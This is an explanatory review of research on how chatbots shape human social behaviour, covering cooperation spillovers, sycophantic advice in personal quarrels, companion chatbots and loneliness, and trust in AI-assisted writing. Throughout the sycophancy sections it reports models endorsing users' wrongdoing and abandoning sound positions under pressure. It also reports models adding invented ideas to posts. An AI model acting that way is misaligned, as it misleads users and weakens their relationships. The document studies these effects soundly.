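Habits people form with machines could carry over to how they treat each other, even if a chatbot never gave moral advice. Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, tested this in two preregistered experiments with 4,171 Americans. Participants played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players decide separately whether to cooperate. Each player earns most by refusing while the other cooperates, but both earn more if both cooperate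 than if both refuse.

Participants played ten rounds with a computer program that the researchers described as either a robot or a person. The program played the same way under both descriptions. It either always cooperated, never cooperated, chose at random or copied the participant's previous move. Everyone then played ten rounds with a new partner they knew was a real person.

People who thought they had played with a robot cooperated less with the new partner. In the first experiment, their odds of cooperating were 0.48 times those of people who thought they had played with a person. But they were also more likely to suspect that the new partner was not real, which could explain the difference.

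The second experiment mostly avoided this problem. The researchers paired people for the second game without regard to how their first partner had played, and suspicion no longer differed detectably between the two groups. The odds of cooperating were now 26% lower after playing with a robot, so someone who would otherwise cooperate 60% of the time would do so about 53% of the time.

Participants in the second experiment also reported less empathy for the robot before the first game. Those who felt less empathy for their first partner later cooperated less with the second, which accounted for part of the carry-over. However, the researchers did not assign empathy at random, and people who feel little empathy for a partner may be less cooperative in general.

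The first partner's behaviour also mattered, whether participants thought that partner was a robot or a person. People whose first partner had cooperated or copied their moves began the second game more cooperatively than people whose first partner had played at random. In the second experiment, this effect disappeared within about five rounds. People whose first partner had never cooperated started the second game normally but cooperated less as it went on. Harrell and Traeger also describe experiments by Zhang and colleagues (2025), in which people who had encountered an unfair algorithm became less willing to punish an unfair person.

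The robots in these games were a picture on a screen and a simple program that could not talk. An LLM might have a different effect, since people cooperate more when they can talk to each other. The second game followed immediately after the first, so the experiments do not show whether people would treat a colleague differently the next day.

Lima and Morisseau (2025), in *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?*, argue against assuming that people who are rude to voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri will become ruder to other people. Companies keep users' conversations private, so nobody outside them knows how common insults are. An insult to a machine may also be a joke, a test of how it will respond or a way to let off steam.

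Lima and Morisseau cite an older study of conversations with a chatbot called Jabberwacky, in which people used insults far more often than they do with each other. The researchers concluded that users knew their words were harmless. If people keep separate standards for machines, their manners towards a chatbot are weak evidence of how they treat other people. Another study found that people who abused robots online were also more abusive in their other posts. The researchers attributed this to personality rather than to a habit carrying over, since someone with an aggressive temper may insult both robots and people.

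These arguments show that the evidence for transferred rudeness is weak, but the transfer may still happen. The cooperation experiments are a reason to take that possibility seriously, because random assignment rules out personality as the explanation. However, these experiments measured decisions about money, and participants had no chance to be polite or rude.

Lima and Morisseau think insults could do more harm when other people are present. A child who hears a parent insult a female-voiced assistant may think this is a normal way to speak to women, even if the parent means it as a joke. But they doubt that assistants should tell users off, as some companies have programmed them to do, because people who feel controlled may insult the machine more. Their evidence for this is indirect. It includes a study of how Chinese students reacted to positive portrayals of gender, not to criticism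 from a chatbot.

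## Chatbots that take the user's side

Chatbots seldom tell users off and more often err by siding with someone who is in the wrong. For example, a man who has fallen out with his sister could ask ChatGPT whether he owes her an apology and be told that he was only standing up for himself. That answer could make him less likely to ring her. If he got used to such answers, his friends might start to seem unsympathetic.

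### Agreement, approval and warmth

Factual sycophancy means agreeing with a false claim, such as a user's statement that Nice is the capital of France. Anyone can check this kind of mistake. Social sycophancy means endorsing the user's conduct or self-image when criticism would be fair. It is harder to detect, because nobody can look up who was right in a family quarrel. It can occur even in a reply that contradicts the user. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who thinks he did something wrong and a chatbot that answers, "You did what's right for you".

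A model can do badly on one kind of sycophancy and well on another. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, note that Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic of a group of models on a test of factual agreement, but the least sycophantic on a test of social sycophancy.

Warmth is a matter of tone. A chatbot can kindly tell a man that he owes his sister an apology, or endorse his behaviour in dry, formal language. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) imagine a user who believes that the earth is flat and has just been humiliated by his peers for it. A good reply would sympathise with him and still tell him that the earth is round. In practice, warmth and sycophancy are hard to separate, because Klem and Peters cite an experiment showing that training a model to be warmer can also make it more sycophantic.

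### Eleven models and a Reddit forum

Cheng and colleagues measured how often 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. They tested the models on 3,027 requests for advice, 6,560 statements about harmful acts, and 2,000 posts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. The researchers used AI to sort the replies and counted only those that clearly endorsed or criticised the action.

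The best-known result is that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In the requests for advice, where that comparison comes from, people endorsed the action 39% of the time. The 49% is probably a difference in percentage points, because the paper's chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate. That would mean the models endorsed the action about 88% of the time, rather than the roughly 58% implied by a relative increase of 49%.

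The researchers picked only Reddit posts where the vote had gone against the poster, yet the models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases. They also endorsed 47% of the harmful acts, which included lying about when documents were sent and pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work.

The human rate of 0% on the Reddit posts follows from how the researchers selected them, and individual readers probably disagreed about many of the posts. A chatbot that answered at random would also have endorsed about half of the posters. The models' 51% rate therefore shows that they often depart from the forum's verdict, but doesn't on its own show that they favour whoever is asking. The requests for advice are better evidence of such favouritism, because people and models answered the same questions and the models were far more approving.

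The forum's readers also have their own ideas about good behaviour, although Cheng and colleagues got similar results using judgements from paid online workers. In a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Meng (2026) accepted that affirming replies change what people do but questioned the method. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes Meng's objection that popular online comments may be a poor guide to real social life, where people flatter each other too.

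In their response to *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues agreed that no single human baseline is ideal, because people treat the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They had compared chatbots with strangers who had no stake in the user's quarrel, because many users expect a chatbot to be impartial. They left open whether friends would be more or less lenient than strangers. If a man quarrelled with his sister, his best friend might well tell him that she was being unreasonable. The study therefore shows that models are more approving than strangers, but not that they are more approving than the people users would otherwise have asked.

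### Newer models and both sides of a quarrel

A better test of favouritism gives a chatbot both sides of the same quarrel in separate conversations, as Klem and Peters did with 1,000 conflicts in a study published in November 2026. In one, a 15-year-old asks whether it was wrong to get angry with their mother for going out for drinks without making dinner. In the rewritten version, the mother asks whether she was wrong to go. A chatbot that clears them both has sided with whoever was asking. A chatbot that answered at random would clear both sides in a quarter of cases. DeepSeek's V4 Flash cleared both in 43.0% of cases in its consumer app and 82.3% through the direct connection that developers use.

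That difference matters because most research uses the developers' connection. Klem and Peters cite a review of 113 studies of sycophancy, 96% of which relied mainly on it. To compare the two, Klem and Peters also gave each chatbot 1,000 posts on which the Reddit forum had blamed the poster. They recorded whether each reply validated the user, softened its criticism or accepted the user's version of events. The table combines those three measures with the test of both sides.

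| Chatbot | Sycophantic replies in the consumer app | Through developer access |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |

In three of the four cases, the public gets a more sycophantic chatbot than researchers usually test. Klem and Peters suspect that companies give their apps extra instructions to be friendly, but they could not identify the cause. The totals are also hard to compare with the 51% in the earlier study, because softening criticism is sometimes just polite.

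Pulipaka and colleagues tested more recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and scored warmth separately from sycophancy. Another LLM played a user who kept pressing for the answer he wanted over five messages. The models gave way or flattered the user in 26% to 64% of 390 conversations, depending on the model. Their most common failure was to abandon a sound position because the user insisted without offering new evidence. About 94% of the failures came after the first reply, so single-question tests would miss most of them. Grok 4.6 was the least sycophantic model but also the coldest, and ignored or mishandled the user's feelings in 26% of a separate set of conversations. The other seven models each did so in at most 5.5%.

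The researchers wrote two versions of every scenario and preferred the one on which a test model had failed, so these percentages do not measure how often sycophancy happens in everyday use. Anthropic used a classifier to find real conversations from March and April 2026 in which people sought personal guidance from Claude. It reported sycophancy in 9% of those conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic was evaluating its own product, but one would also expect a lower rate in real conversations because many people who ask for advice have done nothing that calls for criticism. The company also reported that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships.

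### Imagined disputes and real ones

To find out how such replies affect people, Cheng and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum. In each dispute, the forum had blamed the poster and GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Participants read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot that endorsed their behaviour or one that criticised it.

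Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they thought they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. The table compares people who got the affirming reply with those who got the critical one.

| Experiment | Participants | Sense of being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral wording | 804 | +2.07 points (62%) | −1.34 points (28%) |
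| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as from AI or a person | 801 | +1.55 points (43%) | −1.04 points (21%) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The differences are easier to interpret in points than in percentages, because the percentages depend on a scale that starts at 1. In the live chats, people rated their sense of being right at roughly 5.2 on average after affirmation and 4.2 after criticism. Judging from the paper's margins of error, that is an effect of about d = 0.6. The effect on willingness to repair was much smaller, at about d = 0.25.

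The live chats are the better guide to ordinary life because people discussing a real quarrel have more to go on than the chatbot's reply. They remember the other person, earlier quarrels and what relatives said, while someone imagining a quarrel knows little beyond what is on the page and the reply. The imagined disputes were also ones in which the forum had found the user at fault, whereas some people in the live chats may have been in the right, and affirming them would have done little harm.

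The experiments measured what people intended to do, and nobody checked whether they later apologised. The letters that participants wrote to the other person are slightly closer to a measure of behaviour. 75% of people who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault in their letters, compared with 50% of those who had read affirmation.

A warm, informal style had no detectable effect on either rating. Neither did telling people that the reply came from a human, although they trusted it more when they believed that. In the die-rolling experiments, the source of dishonest advice also made no difference to its effect. A reply's content seems to matter more than its tone or source. The affirming replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may explain their effect, since users may not consider that view unless prompted.

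People who rated the adviser as objective were more strongly affected. But they gave this rating after reading the adviser's reply, so the verdict in the reply could have influenced it.

### Affirmation compared with what?

In these experiments, the chatbot that did not affirm people disapproved of what they had done, so the results measure the difference between approval and disapproval. Suppose the man would rate himself 4.7 out of 7 without any advice, 5.2 after approval and 4.2 after disapproval. Approval would then account for only half of the one-point gap. The gap could even come entirely from disapproval making people doubt themselves, in which case approval would not have changed their ratings. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral reply because, when they tried one, people often took it as mild approval.

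In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding, while others decided without one. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic by the researchers' measure, offering 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet people who talked to it ended up further from their initial leanings than people who had no chatbot. The choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions moved closer together by 0.22 standard deviations.

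Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had wrongly predicted that the chatbot would push people further the way they were leaning. The chatbot probably moderated people's choices because even a flattering adviser brings up considerations the user had missed. A version instructed to be more sycophantic moderated choices less, but even that version did not make them detectably more extreme than they were without a chatbot.

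Dividing money with a stranger differs from a family quarrel, in which pride is at stake and the chatbot is given only one person's account. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) examined personal conflicts directly. Its preregistered study of 1,099 people compared an affirming chatbot with a neutral one that presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. After one conversation, users of the affirming chatbot did not blame the other person more and were no worse at taking that person's perspective.

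If the sample split evenly between the two chatbots, the study had a good chance of detecting any effect above about d = 0.17, so a large effect on blame is unlikely. This seems to conflict with the findings of Cheng and colleagues, but both could be correct. The studies measured different outcomes, and the man could feel surer that he was right, and less inclined to ring his sister, without thinking any worse of her. They also used different comparisons. If much of the effect in the earlier experiments came from the comparison chatbot's criticism, the effect would be smaller when that chatbot was neutral.

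The difference in comparisons probably explains more than the difference in questions, because people who feel they are right about a quarrel usually also blame the other person. An experiment that compared affirming, neutral and critical chatbots with no chatbot, and asked all the questions from both studies, would settle which difference matters more. Until then, there is good evidence that an affirming chatbot leaves people surer of themselves than a critical one does, but only weak evidence on whether it leaves them surer than consulting nobody.

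### Three weeks of affirmation

Cheng's larger worry, according to Stanford (2026), is that people will lose the skills they need for difficult social situations. A single conversation can't test that, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 Americans, recruited to match the population on age, gender and ethnicity. They randomly assigned participants to an affirming, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user's plan was questionable and uncritical support might do harm. All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o with the same instructions about tone.

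Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to take a personal problem to their chatbot and how inclined they were to take it to friends and family. The gap between the two ratings was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale in the affirming group than in the neutral group (d = 0.19). By the end, people in the affirming group were nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot as friends and family. They also reported stronger intentions to follow its advice, which was more self-centred than the other chatbots' advice.

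People in the affirming group were also less satisfied with their real-world social contact than those in the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7, d = 0.20). The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people, so affirmation seems to have changed how people felt about social contact without making them withdraw from it.

A difference of 0.19 points is small, and the researchers had listed satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure. Of their four main outcomes, only people's inclination to seek advice from the chatbot changed detectably. How well they felt understood by others, how open they were to being wrong and how highly they rated themselves did not. The comparison is with a neutral chatbot, so it does not show that people who used the affirming one were less satisfied than they would have been with no chatbot. About 16% of people with a chatbot did not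 complete all the sessions, although the rate was similar for all three chatbots.

Ibrahim and colleagues think that a chatbot's effortless understanding makes people judge their friends by a higher standard. People in the neutral group felt better understood by the humans in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. In the affirming group, the difference was only 0.13 points. They estimate that this narrower gap accounts for 41% of the fall in satisfaction. However, they did not randomly assign how understood people felt, and someone whose friends had let him down that week might both enjoy his social life less and find the chatbot more understanding by comparison.

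A shorter experiment supports their explanation. After one conversation about a personal problem, 592 people thought about discussing the same problem with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had talked to the affirming chatbot expected to need more effort to make that person understand them (d = 0.18). They were also more likely to feel that they had talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). The man might therefore see his friends as often as before but never mention the quarrel with his sister, and so never hear from them that he should ring her. Three weeks is too short to tell whether such an effect would grow, level off or disappear as the novelty wore off.

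### Why companies have a reason to keep it

People tend to like being affirmed. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people had short conversations with an affirming, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without knowing which was which, and chose the one they most wanted to continue with. The affirming chatbot got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than anyone else to say it gave the most useful advice.

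Participants in a study by Cheng and colleagues also preferred affirming replies, rating them 9% to 15% higher in quality than critical ones, and were 13% more inclined to return for advice after receiving them. They trusted the affirming chatbot more, and many called it fair or objective when it had only repeated their own view.

A chatbot can come to take its users' side without its developer intending it. Training favours the replies that raters like, and a company that tracks how often users come back will see more affirmation as an improvement. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT fawn over its users. The company later said it had given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened other checks on sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues conclude that competition alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

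There is evidence that users' preference for agreeable chatbots has a limit. In an experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, people found an extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and there was weak evidence that they were less willing to use it again. The researchers also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time. Existing chatbots may already be about as agreeable as most users want. If so, companies have little reason to make them more sycophantic, but may still lose users if they make them much less so.

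The 54.6% figure may also overstate the appeal of affirmation in the long run. Each conversation in that experiment had only three exchanges, so participants could tell whether a chatbot was pleasant but couldn't see the results of following its advice. People whose relationships suffered after they followed such advice might choose differently.

### Companion chatbots and loneliness

Some people use chatbots mainly for company. Character.AI, for instance, lets users talk to invented friends, romantic partners, therapists and characters from fiction. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that some studies found that companion chatbots reduce loneliness, while others linked their use to more of it. Both findings could be right, because a conversation at midnight may relieve loneliness that night but make the user less likely to accept an invitation the next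 day.

In a four-week trial in 2025, the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned participants to type to a chatbot or speak to one with either a neutral or an engaging voice. The researchers also varied what participants talked about. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) reports that both the form and the type of conversation influenced emotional dependence and problematic use. People who trusted the chatbot more at the start, or found it more socially attractive, became more dependent on it.

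The trial is less informative about loneliness. The people who used the chatbot most each day also tended to be lonelier at the end, but they had chosen how long to talk. Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial had no comparison group without one.

Zhang and colleagues ran a longer study, but without random assignment. They surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, when they were also more likely to use them for companionship and to confide in them. At the follow-up, heavier users spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others reported lower well-being. The researchers interpret this as a sign that chatbots displace human company.

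The associations are weak. The researchers estimated that initial use one standard deviation higher was associated, through continued use, with well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later. They detected no direct link between initial use and later well-being after adjusting for continued use and how people felt at the start.

The order of events is also uncertain. Participants reported time spent with others only at the follow-up, when they also reported their current chatbot use and well-being. Suppose a woman moves to a new city six months after the first survey. She knows nobody there, feels low and begins talking to a chatbot every evening. At the follow-up she would report heavy use, little company and low well-being, as if the chatbot had displaced her friends. Adjusting for how she felt a year earlier would not rule out this explanation, because she was happy then.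 An illness or a job with night shifts could have the same effect.

Loneliness could also be both a cause and a result of chatbot use. A lonely person may turn to a chatbot, find it easier than meeting people, and become lonelier. Two surveys a year apart are too few to follow that sequence. As friendship with a chatbot becomes more acceptable, people who are not lonely may befriend chatbots too, which would weaken the association with loneliness even if the chatbots had not changed.

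The study also lost 63% of its original participants, which adds to the difficulty. Most of the dropouts had simply left Prolific, where the researchers recruited them. But the people who returned had been less happy at the start than those who dropped out, and had used the chatbots less intensively. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this statistically, but the correction works only to the extent that their model accounts for why people left.

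An experiment could separate the explanations. Researchers could pay a randomly chosen half of a group of regular users to give up their companion chatbot for a month, as economists once did with Facebook users, and compare how often the two halves saw their friends.

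## Trust between people when AI may have written the message

People use LLMs to write to each other, which can affect friendships and working relationships. A landlord's AI-written letter about a rent increase, for example, may make a better impression on his tenant than his own words would have, but a worse one if the tenant learns or suspects that AI wrote it. Most of the evidence suggests that readers tend to trust the writer more, or at least no less, when they do not know that AI helped, and less when they know or suspect it.

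### Readers who do not know

*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of readers unaware that AI was used. In the main experiment, 1,501 British adults each considered three political proposals, such as compulsory COVID-19 vaccination. For each one, they rated their agreement, listed their reasons in bullet points and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from the rating, the bullet points or the finished paragraph, and the participants edited it until it reflected their opinion.

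Writers changed the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, and usually slightly. In 63% of cases they preferred it to their own for explaining their opinion to someone, and in about half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better. Convenience probably doesn't explain this preference, because they had already written their own paragraph.

Another 10,017 people then rated the paragraphs and their writers, with no mention of AI. The AI versions made the same writers seem more extreme in their opinions (by 4.5 points out of 100), more confident (by 7.8) and more optimistic (by 9.6). The odds of readers placing the writers in a higher education bracket were also 5.3 times as high with the AI versions. These comparisons leave out the 16% of cases in which writers preferred their own paragraph, since those writers would presumably not have sent the AI version.

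As a result, readers' impressions matched the writers' descriptions of themselves less closely. Most writers also disliked the idea of seeming more extreme, but warning them about this did not change which version they chose.

AI changed the impression most for people whose own writing was weak. Writers who seemed less confident than 90% of the others in their own paragraphs gained 18.3 points in apparent confidence, compared with 2.6 points for those who had seemed more confident than 90%.

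To test whether such impressions affect behaviour, Röttger and colleagues had 802 new readers play a trust game. For each of four paragraphs, a reader got 20p and decided how much of it to send to the author. Readers believed the author would receive three times that amount and could return any amount of it. Readers sent 1.56p more, on average, when the paragraph was the AI's version. Another 7,996 people rated their agreement with a proposal before and after reading a paragraph about it, and the AI versions shifted their ratings 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale.

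Both effects came mainly from paragraphs in which AI had changed the impression most:

| Change in the impression of the writer | Extra money sent (of 20p) | Extra persuasion (of 100 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.58p | None detected |
| Large | 2.49p | 2.87 |
| Overall | 1.56p | 1.41 |

The researchers call such changes distortions and conclude that distortion, rather than AI help as such, produces the extra trust. But their measure averages 20 ratings, including how clear and informative the paragraph is, so a paragraph could score as highly distorted because it was much better than the original. Since weak writers' paragraphs changed most, AI may have partly removed a penalty for bad writing. The overall figures also come from an unusual sample, because the researchers picked the 200 pairs of paragraphs with the largest changes and the 200 with the smallest.

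Still, both paragraphs in a pair represented the same person, so readers who sent more money after reading the AI's version were not responding to a more honest person.

A smaller experiment found no extra trust in AI-revised posts. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 3, a small Google model, revise six real posts from before 2020. The 214 participants' trustworthiness ratings for the original and revised posts differed by only 0.016 points on a five-point scale, and the margin of error rules out a difference much above 0.1.

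The two results are compatible. LinkedIn users tend to write fairly polished posts, and under three of the four instructions the models only had to refine the text, so the AI had less to improve than it did with a list of bullet points. In the trust game, too, AI help earned people little extra money when it barely changed the impression they made.

The fourth instruction asked the models to add an idea that the original post did not contain. Readers rated these posts 0.23 points more trustworthy than posts the models had only refined. They could not know that a model had invented part of the content, and the supposed author had never checked it.

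### Suspicion

Distrust of AI-written messages appeared in experiments before ChatGPT existed. In *AI-Mediated Communication*, Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019) showed people Airbnb profiles that the hosts had written themselves. In the first experiment, some participants believed that the hosts had written every profile, and others believed that an AI system had generated them all. Both groups rated the hosts' trustworthiness at an average of 66.64 out of 100.

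In two further experiments, participants believed that they were seeing a mixture of AI-written and human-written profiles. They now trusted hosts less if a profile was labelled as AI-written or if they suspected that it was. The researchers named this the Replicant Effect, after the artificial humans in *Blade Runner*. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024) reports that other researchers have since found the effect in chats and online dating, and that people also trusted emails less after learning that AI had helped to write them.

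Participants trusted AI-written profiles less when they were mixed with human-written ones, perhaps because they wondered why some hosts hadn't bothered to write their own when others had. When every host uses the same system, using it reveals nothing about any particular host. Another possible explanation is that people often rate things by comparing them, and participants who believed that AI wrote every profile had no human-written ones to compare them with.

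People often suspect the wrong person of using AI. In the LinkedIn experiment, Joos and colleagues later asked participants whether AI had altered each post. They were right 49% of the time, wrong 38% and undecided otherwise. They mostly assumed that a person had written the post, so they recognised 67% of the original posts but only 43% of the altered ones. Telling the models not to sound like AI did not make the changes harder to detect. Participants identified 45% of those posts, compared with 39% of the posts that the models refined in their usual style.

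People rely on plausible but unreliable clues to judge whether a person or an AI wrote something. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) found that readers associate contractions, the word "I" and stories about family with human authors. An LLM can easily supply all three, and the study showed that AI could produce text that people judged more human than human writing. Readers may instead suspect a person who writes formally and never mentions her family. In another experiment, a reader of a human-written research summary first guessed that its author was not a native English speaker, then decided that it might be the work of an LLM.

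People also complain about AI authorship when no researcher has raised the subject. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) analysed 863 critical Amazon reviews of bestselling books and found that in 4.4% of them the reviewer suspected the book was AI-generated. The share was 35% (13 of 37 reviews) for books about generative AI and 5.7% for gardening books. Some reviewers gave specific evidence, such as an author who did not seem to exist. Others used "AI-generated" to mean shallow, so some of them may have disliked the book before they suspected AI. Similarly, a tenant who already resents his landlord may be quicker to conclude that AI wrote the landlord's letter.

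Joos and colleagues saw a hint of the same penalty. Participants who said they had judged posts by whether they sounded like AI tended to rate the altered posts lower. This was only a weak correlation, but it suggests that an average effect of zero can include people who trust AI-altered posts less.

### Writers who admit it

In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) ran 13 experiments and found that people trusted others less when they disclosed using AI. Trust fell in every experiment, and more than 5,000 people took part in total, according to Ober (2025) in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Students trusted a professor 16% less if he used AI for grading, investors trusted a firm 18% less if its advertisement disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less.

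Disclosing AI use lowered trust in the writer even when the writer said that AI had only proofread the text or that a person had checked the result. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Schilke and Reimann report that it fell less, but still fell, among people who liked technology and considered AI accurate.

Their later paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), examines why disclosing AI use lowers trust. The researchers first analysed people's written comments on AI use and then ran an experiment with imagined situations. They propose that disclosure makes a person's way of working seem less normal, which makes the person seem less committed to the job and, in turn, less authentic. For example, if a manager says she used ChatGPT to shortlist job candidates, colleagues who expect hiring to work differently may wonder whether she cares about the decision and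 whether the shortlist reflects her own judgement. The experiment supports this sequence, but the researchers randomly assigned only whether AI use was disclosed, so the order of the steps is less certain than the fall in trust.

The kind of message matters as well. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 261 Japanese readers each rated the writers of four texts. The researchers then told them what share of each text AI had written or edited, highlighted those sentences and asked for new ratings. GPT-4o had written all the texts, with small corrections by a person, and the stated shares were random.

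Trust fell further as the stated share of AI writing rose. It fell most for personal messages, such as a letter of thanks or a note to a friend in hospital. One reader, told that AI had written a tenth of an apology, said, "I can't help but question whether it's truly sincere." Readers who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI were more forgiving.

Some readers were told, falsely, that AI had written none of the text. One of them then rated the author of a policy report as more intelligent and sincere than before. Everyone rated each text before and after the disclosure, so participants could easily guess what the study was about, which may have exaggerated the changes. But the belief that a person had done the work clearly made some difference to the ratings, even when it was false.

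### Thanks, apologies and blame

Readers may rate a sender lower after AI use is disclosed because they take it as a sign of a cold or careless person, or simply because they learn less about the sender from the message. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, separated these explanations by including unpleasant messages, such as ones that blame others. If readers take AI use as a sign of coldness, a sender who blames others should look even colder after disclosure. If they only treat the message as weaker evidence about the sender, that person should look no colder and might even look a little warmer.

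In their first experiment, 119 people imagined helping to run a neighbourhood event that went badly, and then read a message from a friend called John. He either apologised or blamed them. Half of the messages carried a label saying that AI had helped to write parts of them. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person would be to write that way, and how likely a cold person would be. The researchers combined the two answers:

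strength of the evidence for warmth = rating for a warm person / (rating for a warm person + rating for a cold person)

For instance, if a participant gives 9 for a warm person and 3 for a cold one, the score is 9 / 12 = 0.75, so the message is evidence of warmth. Equal ratings give 0.5, meaning the message is not evidence either way. The apology scored 0.75 on average without the label and 0.50 with it. The blaming message's score rose from 0.39 to 0.50 with the label, although that change could be due to chance.

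In a preregistered second experiment, 280 people rated John's warmth from 1 to 7 after reading one of four kinds of message:

| Message | Warmth without a label | Warmth with an AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Bragging | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The label lowered John's warmth rating by about a point when he thanked someone or apologised, and had no detectable effect when he bragged or blamed. With about 35 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a fall of 0.3 points for the unpleasant messages, but not a fall as large as that for the pleasant messages. The warmth ratings therefore fit better with the idea that AI use weakens the evidence a message gives about its sender than with the idea that it suggests a cold character. The claim that a label makes an unkind message look kinder has less support, because neither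 experiment found a reliable increase.

John's perceived competence, however, fell from 4.70 to 4.09 when the label appeared, with no clear difference between the kinds of message. When asked why he had used AI, most people guessed that he had trouble finding the right words or was short of time, and very few guessed that he did not care. So readers seem to think a writer who uses AI is less able, but they rarely take it as a sign that he doesn't care.

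By this account, a landlord risks less by using AI to write a notice of a rent increase than by using it to write a condolence letter, because the tenant doesn't expect a rent notice to show that the landlord is kind.

### What effort reveals

Biologists and economists have a theory of why effort persuades people. A signal is an observable act from which others infer a quality they can't see. It is reliable if people who lack that quality find it harder or more expensive to send. Jakesch and colleagues borrow an example from the researcher Judith Donath: anyone can write "I go to Cornell" in an online profile, but it is much harder to get an email address from the university. A careful letter used to be a reliable signal that the writer cared, because it took time that an indifferent person would not spend.

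Suppose an employer receives 200 applications, half from committed people and half from uncommitted people. If 80% of the committed applicants and 20% of the uncommitted ones write a good letter, the employer receives 80 good letters from committed people and 20 from uncommitted people. An applicant who writes a good letter therefore has an 80% chance of being committed.

Now suppose half of each group use an AI that always writes well. Of the 100 committed applicants, 50 send good letters written by the AI and 40 of the other 50 write good letters themselves, which makes 90. Of the 100 uncommitted applicants, 50 send good letters written by the AI and 10 of the other 50 write good letters themselves, which makes 60. The employer now has 150 good letters, and the chance that a good letter comes from a committed applicant has fallen to 90 / 150, or 60%.

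| Share of applicants using AI | Share of letters that are good | Chance of commitment, good letter | Chance of commitment, poor letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| A quarter | 62.5% | 68% | 20% |
| Half | 75% | 60% | 20% |
| All | 100% | 50% | No poor letters |

Part of the loss falls on people who didn't use the AI. A committed applicant who spends an evening writing her letter now gets 60% credit for it instead of 80%, though the letter is just as good. A poor letter still counts against its writer as much as before, so people who write badly have a strong reason to start using the AI.

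Disclosure would restore some of the lost information. If the employer knew which letters came from AI, those letters would indicate a 50% chance of commitment, the same as for applicants in general, and a good letter written without AI would again indicate an 80% chance. Admitting AI use would lower the employer's estimate by 10 percentage points, even if the employer had nothing against AI. Khadpe and colleagues found this weakening of evidence in apologies. But if uncommitted people use AI more often, admitting it also becomes evidence against the writer. If 30% of committed and 70% of uncommitted applicants used AI, a disclosed AI letter would indicate only a 30% chance of commitment.

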